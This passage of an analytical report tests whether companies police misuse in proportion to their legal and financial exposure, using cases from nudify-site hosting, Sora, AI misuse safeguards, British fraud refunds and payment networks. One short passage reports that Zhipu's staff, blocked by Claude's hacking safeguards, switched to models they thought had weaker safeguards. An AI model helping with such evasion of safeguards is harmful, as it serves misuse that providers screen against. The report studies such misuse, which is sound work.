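Anthropic banned accounts in every case, whoever bore the loss. The main difference is that it changed how Claude works for honest developers to stop copying, but dealt with fraud and propaganda mostly through investigation and detection. This may be partly because a message written for a fake dating profile looks much like one from a legitimate role-playing app, so there may have been no comparable change to make.

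### The companies that keep nudify sites online

Hosts are further from the misuse than model providers. A host may store a nudify site's pages without ever seeing the pictures. Ding and colleagues report that Indicator examined 85 nudify websites in 2025 and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Content delivery means keeping copies of a site's pages on computers around the world so that they load quickly. Google's sign-in service let people log in to 53 of the sites with their Google accounts.

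Amazon told *WIRED* that its terms require customers to obey the law and that it acts quickly on reports of violations. Google said that some of the sites broke its rules and that it was taking action against them. Cloudflare had not replied when the magazine published. Amazon's answer fits the model's prediction that a company with almost no exposure to unreported misuse will wait for a complaint.

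Revenue can't explain much of this. Indicator estimated that the whole business earned about $36 million a year. Even if the sites spent a quarter of that on hosting, it would be less than 0.01% of the $108 billion that Amazon's cloud division earned in 2024. Google's sign-in service is free, so Google lost no fees by withdrawing it. The companies also lost almost nothing because of the sites, and apparently nobody had the job of looking for such sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that the mainstream providers were apparently still unaware in 2026, after reporters had been asking Amazon and Google about such sites for months. Counting Indicator's 85 sites again would be a simple way to find out whether the reporters' questions had a lasting effect.

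A single supplier can shut down a large site by withdrawing its service. Mr.DeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, had more than 650,000 users. In May 2025, it announced that it could not continue because a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service, causing a loss of data. By Kraakman's test the refusal worked, because the site closed instead of moving to another supplier, though its users could still go to other sites.

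The supplier's name is not public, so we can't tell what it stood to lose. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act about a week earlier, but the act's removal duty doesn't cover a site's suppliers.

### Should a cloud company know its customers?

American cloud companies, unlike banks, generally don't have to verify who their customers are. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to change this for foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect a foreign customer's name, address and source of payment, and to verify the customer's identity. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained very powerful AI models. The department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have imposed a narrower duty on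 companies that operate very large computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it.

Verified identities would make some abusers easier to sue, and so less judgment-proof. But the federal proposal was aimed mainly at foreign hackers and military rivals, and would not cover an American who ran a nudify site. A foreign operator could register through a shell company, as some nudify sites already do to take payments. Identity checks would not have stopped Storm-2139 either, because it used keys belonging to real customers who could have passed them.

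Anthropic has introduced identity checks, though no such rule requires them. It checks users when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries where it doesn't sell, and it bans accounts that fail. The checks protect both the public and Anthropic, which would otherwise be more exposed to unpaid use and copying. A host that loses nothing from a nudify site has no similar reason to pay for checks or risk annoying customers.

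### Sora and four kinds of victim

OpenAI's video app Sora, released on 30 September 2025, shows how one company treated different victims of the same product. Sora turned written descriptions into short, realistic videos. OpenAI allowed videos of film characters unless the owner objected. It also allowed videos of dead public figures. Living people were supposed to appear only after they had recorded themselves for a feature called Cameo and chosen who could use their likeness.

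| Who could be harmed | Rule at launch | What OpenAI changed | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film studios | Characters available unless the owner objected | Promised owners control closer to prior consent | 3 |
| Estates of famous people | Dead public figures available | Blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and let other estates ask for the same | 16 |
| Famous performers | Consent required, but some appeared anyway | Strengthened the block after complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and his union | 20 |
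| Private persons | Consent required | Let people set limits on how others used their Cameo | About 5 |

The studios, which posed the largest legal threat, got the quickest change to a rule that hurt them. Disney and Universal had sued another image generator, Midjourney, for copyright infringement that June. King's estate also had unusually strong rights, because Georgia's highest court held in 1982, in a case about King himself, that control over the commercial use of a person's likeness survives death. Many states give families less protection or none.

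The treatment of private persons is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because they were the least able to sue yet were protected by the strictest rule from the first day. OpenAI had a commercial reason to protect them, since the app depended on people recording themselves so that friends could put them in videos, and few would do so if strangers could use the recordings freely. It may also have wanted to avoid a scandal over intimate deepfakes, or simply have thought that requiring consent was right.

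The days in the table are only a rough guide to effort, because the complaints began at different times and it is easier to block a list of famous characters than to recognise every private face. But when the rules failed, performers could rely on a union and two large talent agencies to negotiate with OpenAI, while private people had to use a reporting button.

### Precautions against biological and cyber misuse

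Model providers spend heavily on preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons or break into computers, even though no court has made a provider pay for such harm. In a test system Anthropic's researchers described in early 2025, classifiers that screened out dangerous scientific questions increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24%. Providers also lose some sales when they vet customers. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models off general sale, and it argues in its September report that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

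Anthropic also searched for unreported misuse in 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. This is costly, unprompted enforcement against paying customers, which is evidence against the hypothesis by the criteria in the first section.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the exposure is real but rare. Suppose a company worth $500 billion would be ruined if its model helped cause an epidemic. Precautions that cut the yearly chance of that by one in 10,000 would be worth $50 million a year to its owners. But a small enough chance of a large enough disaster could justify almost any precaution, so this version of the hypothesis is very hard to test. Shavell's argument about judgment-proof wrongdoers also applies. If the epidemic did $10 trillion of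 damage, the company could lose only its $500 billion, so its owners would still have too little reason to prevent it.

Some of the precautions also protect the company's own business. Zhipu, a Chinese company that sells its models abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic says that its safeguards against hacking spoiled the attempt, and that Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Safeguards against biological misuse have a less obvious commercial benefit, although careful business customers may prefer a provider that has them.

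Regulation doesn't explain the earliest precautions. California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic introduced its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, four months before the governor signed that law, though it may have expected such a law or hoped to influence its contents. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so it gives developers no added reason to prevent fake nudes of individual women.

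Conviction probably also affects what Anthropic spends, since several of its founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more attention to safety. The contrast with xAI suggests this too. Both companies work under largely the same American law, yet xAI let Grok undress women in public posts for weeks. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't sell an image generator or own a social network.

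Pressure from the Federal Trade Commission has since increased. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

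The subpoenas came too late to have caused the precautions described here, but they could affect later ones. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company can deceive customers only about something it has told them, so the providers that publish the most about their safeguards may give the agency the most to check. An unfairness claim doesn't require a broken promise, but the agency must prove substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided.

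## What happens when the law moves fraud losses onto intermediaries?

AI model providers have so far paid almost nothing for the frauds that scammers commit with their models. Banks and shops have paid for fraud by others for decades, and several times a law or a card network's rule has changed which of them pays. These changes are the closest thing to an experiment on whether companies do more to stop fraud when they bear more of the loss, because the fraud and the companies stay largely the same. Most of the rules apply whether or not the scammer used AI, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the loss comes from cloned voices, deepfakes or automated messages.

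### Cash machines and chip cards

When an American disputes a cash-machine withdrawal, a 1978 law puts the burden of proof on her bank. If the bank can't show that she authorised the withdrawal, it must refund her, less a limited sum if she lost her card and was slow to report it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. In 1994, a court convicted a police officer, John Munden, of attempted fraud for complaining about withdrawals he said he had not made. He won his appeal two years later.

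Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who gave evidence in such disputes, argued that British banks had grown careless because complaints cost them so little. But his *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) reported that British banks had bought better security hardware than American banks, even though the American banks bore the losses. He concluded that the British hardware served mainly to show diligence. Spending on security can therefore be a poor measure of how hard a bank tries to prevent fraud.

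Anderson's comparison rests on individual cases in two countries that differed in many other ways, and official counts were little help. *The Economics of Online Crime* (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, 2009) describes how Britain's recorded fraud later dropped to almost nothing when the government told victims to report it to their banks instead of the police.

Before the United States switched to chip cards, thieves would copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card and buy goods with it, and the cardholder's bank generally bore the loss. In October 2015, the card networks moved that loss to whichever side lacked chip technology. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, the shop's acquirer paid and usually passed the bill to the shop. Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen 76% at shops with chip readers, and that the number of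 such shops had risen from under 400,000 to about 3 million.

The fall in fraud mostly shows that the technology works, because the chip stops the copying. The new liability probably better explains how quickly shops bought chip readers. Petrol stations, which can need a new pump to fit a new reader, had the liability change delayed until April 2021, and many kept their old readers in the meantime.

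Some of the fraud moved online, because a chip doesn't protect a purchase when the buyer types a card number into a website. The Federal Reserve's payments study estimated that fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so probably only part of that rise came from thieves who had moved from shops.

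### Britain's refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund most people tricked like the grandmother in the first section, who sent bail money to a swindler using a cloned voice. Suppose she is frail and sends £2,000 by bank transfer. Her bank must normally refund her within five business days. It may deduct up to £100 from most customers' refunds, but not if the customer's vulnerability helped the swindler. The firm that held the swindler's account then owes her bank half the refund, or £1,000.

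Banks must refund up to £85,000 per claim, but they can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. The duty to refund doesn't cover transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between two accounts at the same bank. According to Seers's report for Reuters, Britain is still the only country that mandates refunds for this kind of fraud.

The rule changed firms' exposure to fraud losses by different amounts, which makes it a better test than a uniform change. Since 2019, most large banks had followed a voluntary code to refund many victims. In 2023, members of the code returned 68% of what their customers lost, while other firms returned 17%. The firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, whether or not it belonged to the code. The new rule made every receiving firm bear losses and, among sending firms, increased losses most for those outside the code.

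If the hypothesis is right, firms outside the code should have changed the most. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, broadly found this. Members of the code mostly described refinements to what they already did, while firms outside it more often described new systems. At one firm outside the code, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls. The firm then built machine-learning models, began to hold risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. It called the rule "the main driver behind the investment", and its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast.

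One bank that was a member of the code said that without the rule it would not have taken on major work against money mules while another large project was under way. The code had already given the bank a reason to protect its own customers from sending money to swindlers, but the rule also made it pay for receiving such money. The bank's statement is therefore useful evidence of the new charge's effect.

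Frontier Economics also compared fraud as a share of each firm's payments before and after the rule.

| Firms | Change in fraud received | Change in fraud sent |
|---|---|---|
| The five with the highest rates before | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by 43% to 88% |
| The five with the lowest rates before | Fell by up to 23%, or not at all | From a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

The firms with the most to lose improved the most, as the hypothesis predicts. But a firm that has an unusually bad year tends to do better the next, regardless of the law, and some of these firms had weak controls that they might have improved anyway. The rule also took effect everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected firms for comparison. The firms gave other reasons for acting, such as keeping customers' trust and coping with more sophisticated scams.

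A second policy helps to separate the effect of losing money from the effect of bad publicity. From October 2023, the regulator published how much fraud each of the largest banking groups suffered and how much of it they refunded. In interviews, most firms had to be reminded of these figures and said they used them mainly to compare themselves with rivals. Frontier Economics found no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. Publicity alone seems to have changed little, although many of the listed banks were already refunding most victims.

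### Two counts of the same fraud

Frontier Economics estimated that victims lost 21% less to these scams in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell more steeply as a share of all transfers, from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. But the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, shows losses growing 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. The report says refunds are important but are not stopping fraud.

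Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the victim sent the money, while UK Finance used the date the bank closed the claim. The difference matters most for investment scams, because victims may take 18 months on average to report one. Many of the investment scams in UK Finance's 2025 figures therefore probably happened before the rule existed. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) reports that investment losses rose 40% to £221.5 million. That rise works out at about two-thirds of the total increase. UK Finance's figures also include transfers that the rule doesn't cover.

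To compare equivalent periods, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which had made up 80% of losses before the rule. If scammers have since turned to schemes that victims take longer to report, the £73 million figure is too high. Frontier Economics assumed instead that these slower scams fell at the same rate, which would raise the figure to £91 million. UK Finance (2026) objected that classifying scams only by transaction date gives an incomplete picture. That criticism is fair for investment fraud until the late claims arrive.

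Frontier Economics expected that AI tools would have increased fraud without the rule, so the rule may have prevented more fraud than the figures show, but Frontier could not estimate how much more.

### How much of the loss do banks now pay?

In the rule's first 18 months, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of losses in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The share that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65% on a broader measure used by Frontier Economics, which includes rejected claims and many payments outside the rule.

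Firms outside the old code still refund far less than its members. The technical part of Frontier Economics' evaluation reports that their average refund rate rose from 16% to 35%, while the members' average rose from 64% to 73%. Some of the gap comes from differences in record-keeping and from cryptocurrency scams that the rule excludes. But a firm can also reduce its losses by refusing claims, which may be cheaper than catching fraudsters. Firms outside the code deducted the optional charge of up to £100 from 93% of claims, compared with 53% for members. One of them rejected 28% of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, a reason most larger firms hardly ever used.

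Some receiving firms, particularly those that reach the payment system through another bank, have also argued that the rule doesn't apply to them. The victim's bank may then refund her in full and absorb the loss, or it may reject the claim. So who bears the loss can depend on which firm the swindler used.

### Did customers become careless, and did fraud move elsewhere?

The usual objection to refund rules is that people who expect their money back stop being careful. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator saw no sign that caution had declined. That is weak evidence, because gross negligence is so hard to establish that one bank said it had never refused a claim on this ground. Consumers' low awareness of the rule is a better reason to doubt the objection. Only 24% knew about it in January 2025, and the rest are unlikely to have become less careful because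 of it, though this may change as more people learn of it. False claims by customers made up 0.5% of the total by value, and a few firms suspected more than they could prove.

Fraud did grow on payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scams between accounts at the same bank rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the regulator settled the rule. The consumer group Which? (2026) linked the growth in same-bank and international scams to AI, but didn't measure AI's contribution.

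Fraudsters respond to controls. Frontier Economics cites a study of 1.19 million posts on criminal forums, which found that discussion of ways around a new anti-fraud technology increased after companies introduced it. The size of the British shift is still unknown, because international fraud could have grown for other reasons.

If the rule caused all of the growth in international scams, it would roughly break even. Fraud fell by £73 million, while firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork, leaving a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for slower scams and subtracting £39 million for international ones gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true result is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule and the calculation leaves out victims' distress.

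The sums also leave out the harm to honest customers whose payments the banks delayed or blocked. The firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on these mistakes. One said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". A consumer group described an immobile customer who depended on online banking and suffered when her bank froze her account. Before the rule began, the regulator had guessed that such delays would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. At the top of that range, the delays would cancel most or all of the basic gain. A bank bears only part of this cost, so under the second section's model it may block more payments than is good for its customers.

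The British results test only half of the hypothesis, because banks earn almost nothing on an ordinary transfer and so stood to lose little income by stopping fraud.

### Making platforms and phone companies pay

About 69% of British fraud cases, and 30% of losses, begin on an online platform. Another 12% of cases, and 31% of losses, begin with a phone call or text message. Neither platforms nor phone companies owe anything under the refund rule, and Meta has earned large sums from scam advertisements. The Payment Systems Regulator promised in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* to publish figures by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. Publicity did little to change the banks' behaviour, so the hypothesis predicts it will do little to change the platforms'.

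The European Union's planned Payment Services Regulation will put some of the loss on platforms. A payment firm must refund a customer if a fraudster posed as one of its employees, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the firm. A platform that knew of the fraudulent content and failed to remove it must then compensate the payment firm, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Large platforms and search engines must also check that anyone advertising financial services is licensed to sell them in the country concerned, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*.

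The platform's debt to the bank could matter more than its size suggests, because this rule gives the bank a financial reason to report fraudulent advertisements. A defrauded pensioner has little chance of making Facebook remove an advertisement, but Moore and Clayton found that banks were good at getting phishing sites removed. However, the platform becomes liable only after it receives a notice, so the model predicts fast removal after complaints and little searching beforehand. Liability also seems to depend on the bank having refunded someone. If a deepfake of a famous investor persuades a customer to send money to a false fund, nobody has impersonated her bank, so the platform would probably owe nothing.

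The regulation is nearly law. National governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Linklaters expects the rules to apply 21 months after they enter into force (*PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*), so results are unlikely before late 2028.

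European law already protects customers who did not make the payment themselves. A woman in Poland who was selling something online followed a false link and typed her bank details into a copy of her bank's website. A thief then took about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. In October, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the bank must refund her at once and may then try to recover the money by proving her negligence (*Payment services*, 2026). Few banks will think €700 is worth a lawsuit, so whoever has to pay first will often bear the loss.

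Singapore assigns these losses by checklist. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing scams in which a thief obtains a customer's login details and moves her money. Banks must, for example, pause risky actions for 12 hours after a customer activates her account on a new device, and phone companies must block text messages from unauthorised senders. If the bank failed in any of its duties, it pays the whole loss. If only the phone company failed, it pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss. This is a negligence rule with the standard written out in advance, so the model predicts that firms will do what is on the list and little more.

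Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is also based on fault but is much broader. It lets the government require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams, with penalties that can exceed A$50 million. A victim can claim compensation from any of them that broke its duties. The duties bind an industry only after the government designates it, so the framework has not yet produced results to test the hypothesis.

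| Place | When a company must pay | Does it cover a transfer the victim makes because of a cloned voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A swindler tricked the customer into a domestic transfer | Yes, up to £85,000 |
| European Union (planned) | A swindler posed as the customer's payment firm, or made the payment himself | Only if the voice claims to be the payment firm |
| Singapore | A bank or phone company failed in a listed duty and a phishing thief took the money | No |
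| Australia | A bank, phone company or platform broke its duties | Possibly, if a breach contributed |
| United States | Somebody else made the payment without the customer's authority | No |

Some of the British fall in scam losses might have happened without a refund rule, since losses fell by about as much in Australia, a similar country that had no such rule. Australians reported losing about A$2.0 billion to scams in 2024, 26% less than in 2023, according to the country's National Anti-Scam Centre. Australia's framework was not yet law, and the four largest banks had been refunding only 2% to 5% of losses a few years earlier. The threat of liability may still have contributed, because the government had already announced its plans and opened the centre, and the banks had promised new checks.

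### Zelle

American banks rarely have to refund a customer who was tricked into sending money. Zelle, which moves money between American bank accounts within minutes, belongs to Early Warning Services, a company owned by large banks. The federal consumer regulator sued the company and three of its owners over fraud on the network, then dropped the case for good in March 2025. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the company under state law later that year. She alleges that the company knew for years that criminals were using Zelle, left out safeguards it could have added, and advertised the service as safe.

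On 20 July 2026, a New York judge let nearly all of the case go ahead, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The company had argued that it only runs a network and can't be responsible for other people's crimes. The judge held that the complaint concerns the company's own conduct in designing, monitoring and marketing Zelle. At this stage the court had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong.

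The case can't yet show whether liability changes conduct, but the timing of earlier changes gives a hint. In mid-2023, after pressure from senators and the federal regulator, Zelle's banks began to refund victims of some scams in which a swindler poses as a bank or a public body, though no law required them to. The banks may have wanted to prevent a stricter rule or feared that customers would stop using the service. The company's internal documents could show which concern mattered more, if it has to hand them over.

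### Mastercard's rules on scam merchants

Card networks can move losses by contract, as they did with chip cards, but Mastercard's latest rules mainly change how quickly an acquirer must act. Since 24 July 2026, an acquirer has had to open an investigation within 72 hours when signs of a scam reach a set level, and stop the merchant's Mastercard payments if it confirms the scam. Mastercard announced the rules in May in *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts* (Hyman, 2026), which notes that generative AI has made fake shops harder to recognise. Mastercard (2025) had already issued best-practice guidance, including checks on a merchant's owners and business model.

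*What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?*, from the payment company Checkout.com, lists what triggers an investigation. Suppose the fake pan shop in the first section is two months old and sells 600 sets a month. Its acquirer must investigate if refunds and chargebacks together exceed 5% of purchases over 30 days, or about 30 buyers, or if two buyers' banks each report that the shop tricked a customer. The bank reports will usually come first, because most buyers wait weeks before they complain. If the acquirer confirms the scam, it must add the shop to a shared database of merchants that other acquirers have dropped. The special triggers for new merchants apply only above 500 transactions a month, so a swindler could avoid them by opening several smaller shops.

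The new rules leave the acquirer's exposure largely unchanged, but they give it information sooner and less time to act on it. Mastercard is also selling banks a tool that warns them about risky merchants. In a trial with one bank, the tool detected about 80% of the merchants the bank had identified as risky, many of them up to 90 days earlier than the bank did. Mastercard doesn't say how many honest merchants the tool flagged by mistake.

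Visa relies more on financial incentives. A programme it introduced in 2025 combines fines with fee discounts, according to Payments Dive, and lets the acquirer decide how to handle a suspicious merchant. Visa reported in March that nearly half of the acquirers it had flagged improved within one quarter. Some of them would have improved anyway, since Visa flagged them when their figures were at their worst. Most online shops take both cards, and an acquirer that catches a fraudulent merchant will normally drop it altogether, so it will be hard to tell whether Visa's fines or Mastercard's deadline caused the improvement.

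## How well does exposure predict the documented cases, compared with other explanations?

Most of the intermediaries discussed so far did too little. In July 2025, payment companies pushed two online stores into removing or hiding thousands of adult games, although the games were legal in the United States and their characters were fictional. No buyer wanted a refund and no real person had a claim, so this is a good case to check for enforcement that exposure can't explain.

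### Adult games on Steam and Itch.io

Steam, the largest store for PC games, and Itch.io, a much smaller one where independent developers publish their own work, both carried *No Mercy*, a game about incest and rape. After an outcry in April 2025, its developer withdrew it from Steam and Itch.io banned it. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against pornography, said it had found almost 500 more Steam games tagged with rape or incest. On 11 July it published a letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies to stop serving platforms that hosted such games. The evidence for its count of games was thin. According to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*, players assign Steam's tags, sometimes as a joke, and Collective Shout didn't say whether anyone there had played the games.

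By 15 July Valve, which owns Steam, had banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It then withdrew perhaps a few hundred games. Valve told 404 Media (*Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*) that losing payment methods would have stopped customers from buying other games too. This had just happened on a small scale. In early July, before Collective Shout's letter, one of PayPal's banks stopped processing all Steam purchases in several currencies, according to heise online's *Why players can no longer pay with PayPal on Steam* (2025). PayPal kept working on Steam in only six currencies, including dollars and euros. Valve said the bank objected to content on Steam.

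Itch.io went much further, hiding every adult page from its search and browsing pages on 23 July without warning the creators. Dodds, in *‘Financial companies shouldn’t be in this position’*, cites a count of more than 20,000 games. Itch.io's *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains that Steam approves each page before it appears, while anyone can publish on Itch.io. It also says that Itch.io had over 2 million pages and couldn't rely on users' tags. Checking 20,000 pages for ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or about eight weeks for ten people. Itch.io also said that, as a small company, it had "limited ability" to push back.

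Some reports overstated the damage by counting two acclaimed games, *Mouthwashing* and *Consume Me*, among the games affected. The A.V. Club's *Mouthwashing Was Deindexed From itch.io Before Payment Processors Started Pressuring the Site* reports that *Mouthwashing* had disappeared from Itch.io's search before the payment companies intervened. *Consume Me* had not met the site's listing requirements since 2018, according to a correction to PC Gamer's *Itch.io latest in platforms pressured by credit card companies*.

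The payment companies disagreed about who had demanded the games' removal. On 1 August, in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied that it had "evaluated any game or required restrictions of any activity" on game platforms. In PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, Valve replied that it had asked to speak to Mastercard, but Mastercard dealt only with the processors and their banks. Valve said it told the processors that Steam's policy was to sell legal games. The processors rejected this and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, which also covers material that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value".

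Itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, blamed a notice from Visa, according to Slashdot's *Itch.io Starts Returning the Free Games It Removed From Its Store*. Visa said only that it requires "enhanced safeguards" from banks when a legal merchant faces a higher risk of illegal activity. Stripe told Itch.io that its banking partners kept it from supporting sexually explicit content, even though the card networks generally allow it, as GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reported. Free adult games returned to Itch.io's search within about a week, but paid ones did not.

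Exposure explains the lower part of this chain well. By keeping the disputed games, both stores risked losing card payments and, with them, most of their sales. The banks risked a fine from the card networks. The networks risked only their goodwill, and the rule that Valve says the processors cited exists partly to protect Mastercard's goodwill.

The payment companies also bore little of the cost of removing legal games. The International Game Developers Association, quoted in Biometric Update's *Should payment processors dictate online safety compliance*, objected that the removals disproportionately harmed developers of legal games. Those developers could not charge Visa or Stripe for their lost sales. Rainey Reitman, a digital rights activist, told Dodds that closing an account that attracts attention often costs a payment company less than paying staff to resolve the problem.

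### Scoring twelve cases

To compare these events with the earlier ones, we need rules that don't depend on how each case ended:

- **Exposure** includes only refunds, contracts, statutes, lawsuits and threatened fines that existed before the company acted. Fear of bad publicity doesn't count.
- **The prediction** is strong enforcement if exposure plausibly exceeded a year's income from the misuse or the customer, and weak enforcement otherwise.
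- **Enforcement is strong** if the company searched for misuse or checked its customers without a specific complaint, stopped at least nine-tenths of reported misuse within a week, or refused the business altogether.
- **A hit** is a case where the prediction and the visible enforcement agree. A case is unclear if private action could easily change its score.

| Intermediary and misuse | Who bore the first loss | Who could sue or fine the intermediary | Revenue it kept | What set off enforcement | How fast | How far | Score |
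|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web hosts: phishing pages, 2008 | Customers and the impersonated company | In practice, almost nobody | Almost none | The company's complaint | About 4 hours on average | Nearly all known pages | Miss |
| X: fake nudes, 2024 | The woman pictured | Copyright owners, but rarely the woman | Almost none | A report | Within 25 hours, or not at all | All 25 copyright reports, none of 25 nudity reports | Hit |
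| Apple and Google: nudify apps, January 2026 | The woman pictured | Almost nobody | 15–30% of sales | A watchdog's report | Days | Over half the apps | Hit |
| Payment provider: Civitai, 2025 | People imitated | Card networks | Fees from a small merchant | Unknown | Weeks | Whole site | Hit |
| Payment companies: Grok on X, January 2026 | Women and children pictured | Card networks | Fees from a large merchant | Nothing visible | No visible action | No visible action | Unclear |
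| Payment companies: Steam, 2025 | No identifiable person | Card networks | Fees from a large merchant | Probably a campaign | Days or weeks | Some games; one bank dropped Steam | Miss |
| Payment companies: Itch.io, 2025 | No identifiable person | Card networks | Fees from a small merchant | A campaign | 12 days after the letter | All adult pages hidden | Hit |
| Visa: Pornhub's advertising arm, 2022 | An abused girl | The girl, once grown up | Network fees | A court ruling | Within a week | All its Visa payments | Hit |
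| Meta: scam ads in Taiwan, 2024 | Defrauded users | The regulator | Advertising sales | Threatened fines | Before the deadline | All advertisers | Hit |
| Google: advertiser checks, from 2020 | Defrauded users | Almost nobody | Advertising sales | No known demand | About five years | Over 90% of advertisers | Miss |
| British payment firms outside the refund code, 2024 | Defrauded customers | Customers owed a refund | Almost none | The refund rule | Around the start date | New detection systems | Hit |
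| Anthropic: fake news sites, 2026 | Misled readers | Almost nobody | Usage fees | Its own investigation | Apparently before most readers came | Agency banned and named | Miss |

Exposure correctly predicts seven of the twelve cases and gets four wrong, and one is unclear. Twelve cases not chosen at random can't support a statistical claim, and the count depends on some debatable choices. Apple reviews every app before listing it and says it has rejected many nudify apps. If that counts as searching, the prediction fails for the app stores. If the possibility of a network fine doesn't count as exposure, the prediction also fails for Civitai and Itch.io.

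In all four cases that exposure failed to predict, the company did more than its exposure required. None of the twelve companies faced high exposure and did little. X, Visa, Meta and the British firms are the most useful cases, because exposure differed between reports or changed over time within the same company, and enforcement changed with it each time. High exposure therefore looks close to sufficient for strong enforcement, but it isn't necessary. Child sexual abuse images stayed online for 30 days on average despite severe criminal penalties, which would be an exception to this pattern if the hosts had known about the images.

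The Itch.io case also shows that policing isn't necessarily good just because exposure correctly predicts it. Itch.io hid thousands of lawful games because a payment processor faced a possible loss.

### What the other explanations get right

Campaign pressure explains the choice of adult games better than exposure does. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* contrasts these games with Civitai's models, which people used to harm real women. Six weeks after Collective Shout's letter, 47 attorneys general asked payment companies to cut off sellers of intimate deepfakes, but there has been no comparable publicly visible result. Collective Shout had named two stores that any processor could contact the same day, whereas the attorneys general wanted companies to search for a whole category of seller. But open letters alone can't be used to measure campaign pressure.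 PayPal's bank acted before Collective Shout's letter, and according to Dodds, the group had turned its attention to payment companies in May.

Press attention better predicts when a company acts. Apple had removed 28 nudify apps by the day after the Tech Transparency Project's January report, according to Business Today's *Apple, Google pull nudify apps* (2026), and Amazon removed the fake Jane Friedman books once her story spread. But press attention poorly predicts how far a company goes. Grok got much more coverage than Civitai, yet X kept its card payments.

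The bargaining power of a large customer fits both that contrast and Meta's tolerance of advertisers with hundreds of strikes. It also helps explain why Steam withdrew selected games while Itch.io hid everything. But Steam's size did not protect it from PayPal's bank, and Pornhub lost Visa and Mastercard at the height of its popularity.

The difficulty of detecting adult content explains why Stripe served Civitai while it banned performers whose business was obvious. A Stripe representative told Aftermath, "We do not support adult content," but Stripe could apply that rule only to content it recognised. Difficulty of detection doesn't explain why Apple and Google missed apps that anyone could find by searching for "nudify", or why Civitai kept models that users had labelled with a celebrity's name.

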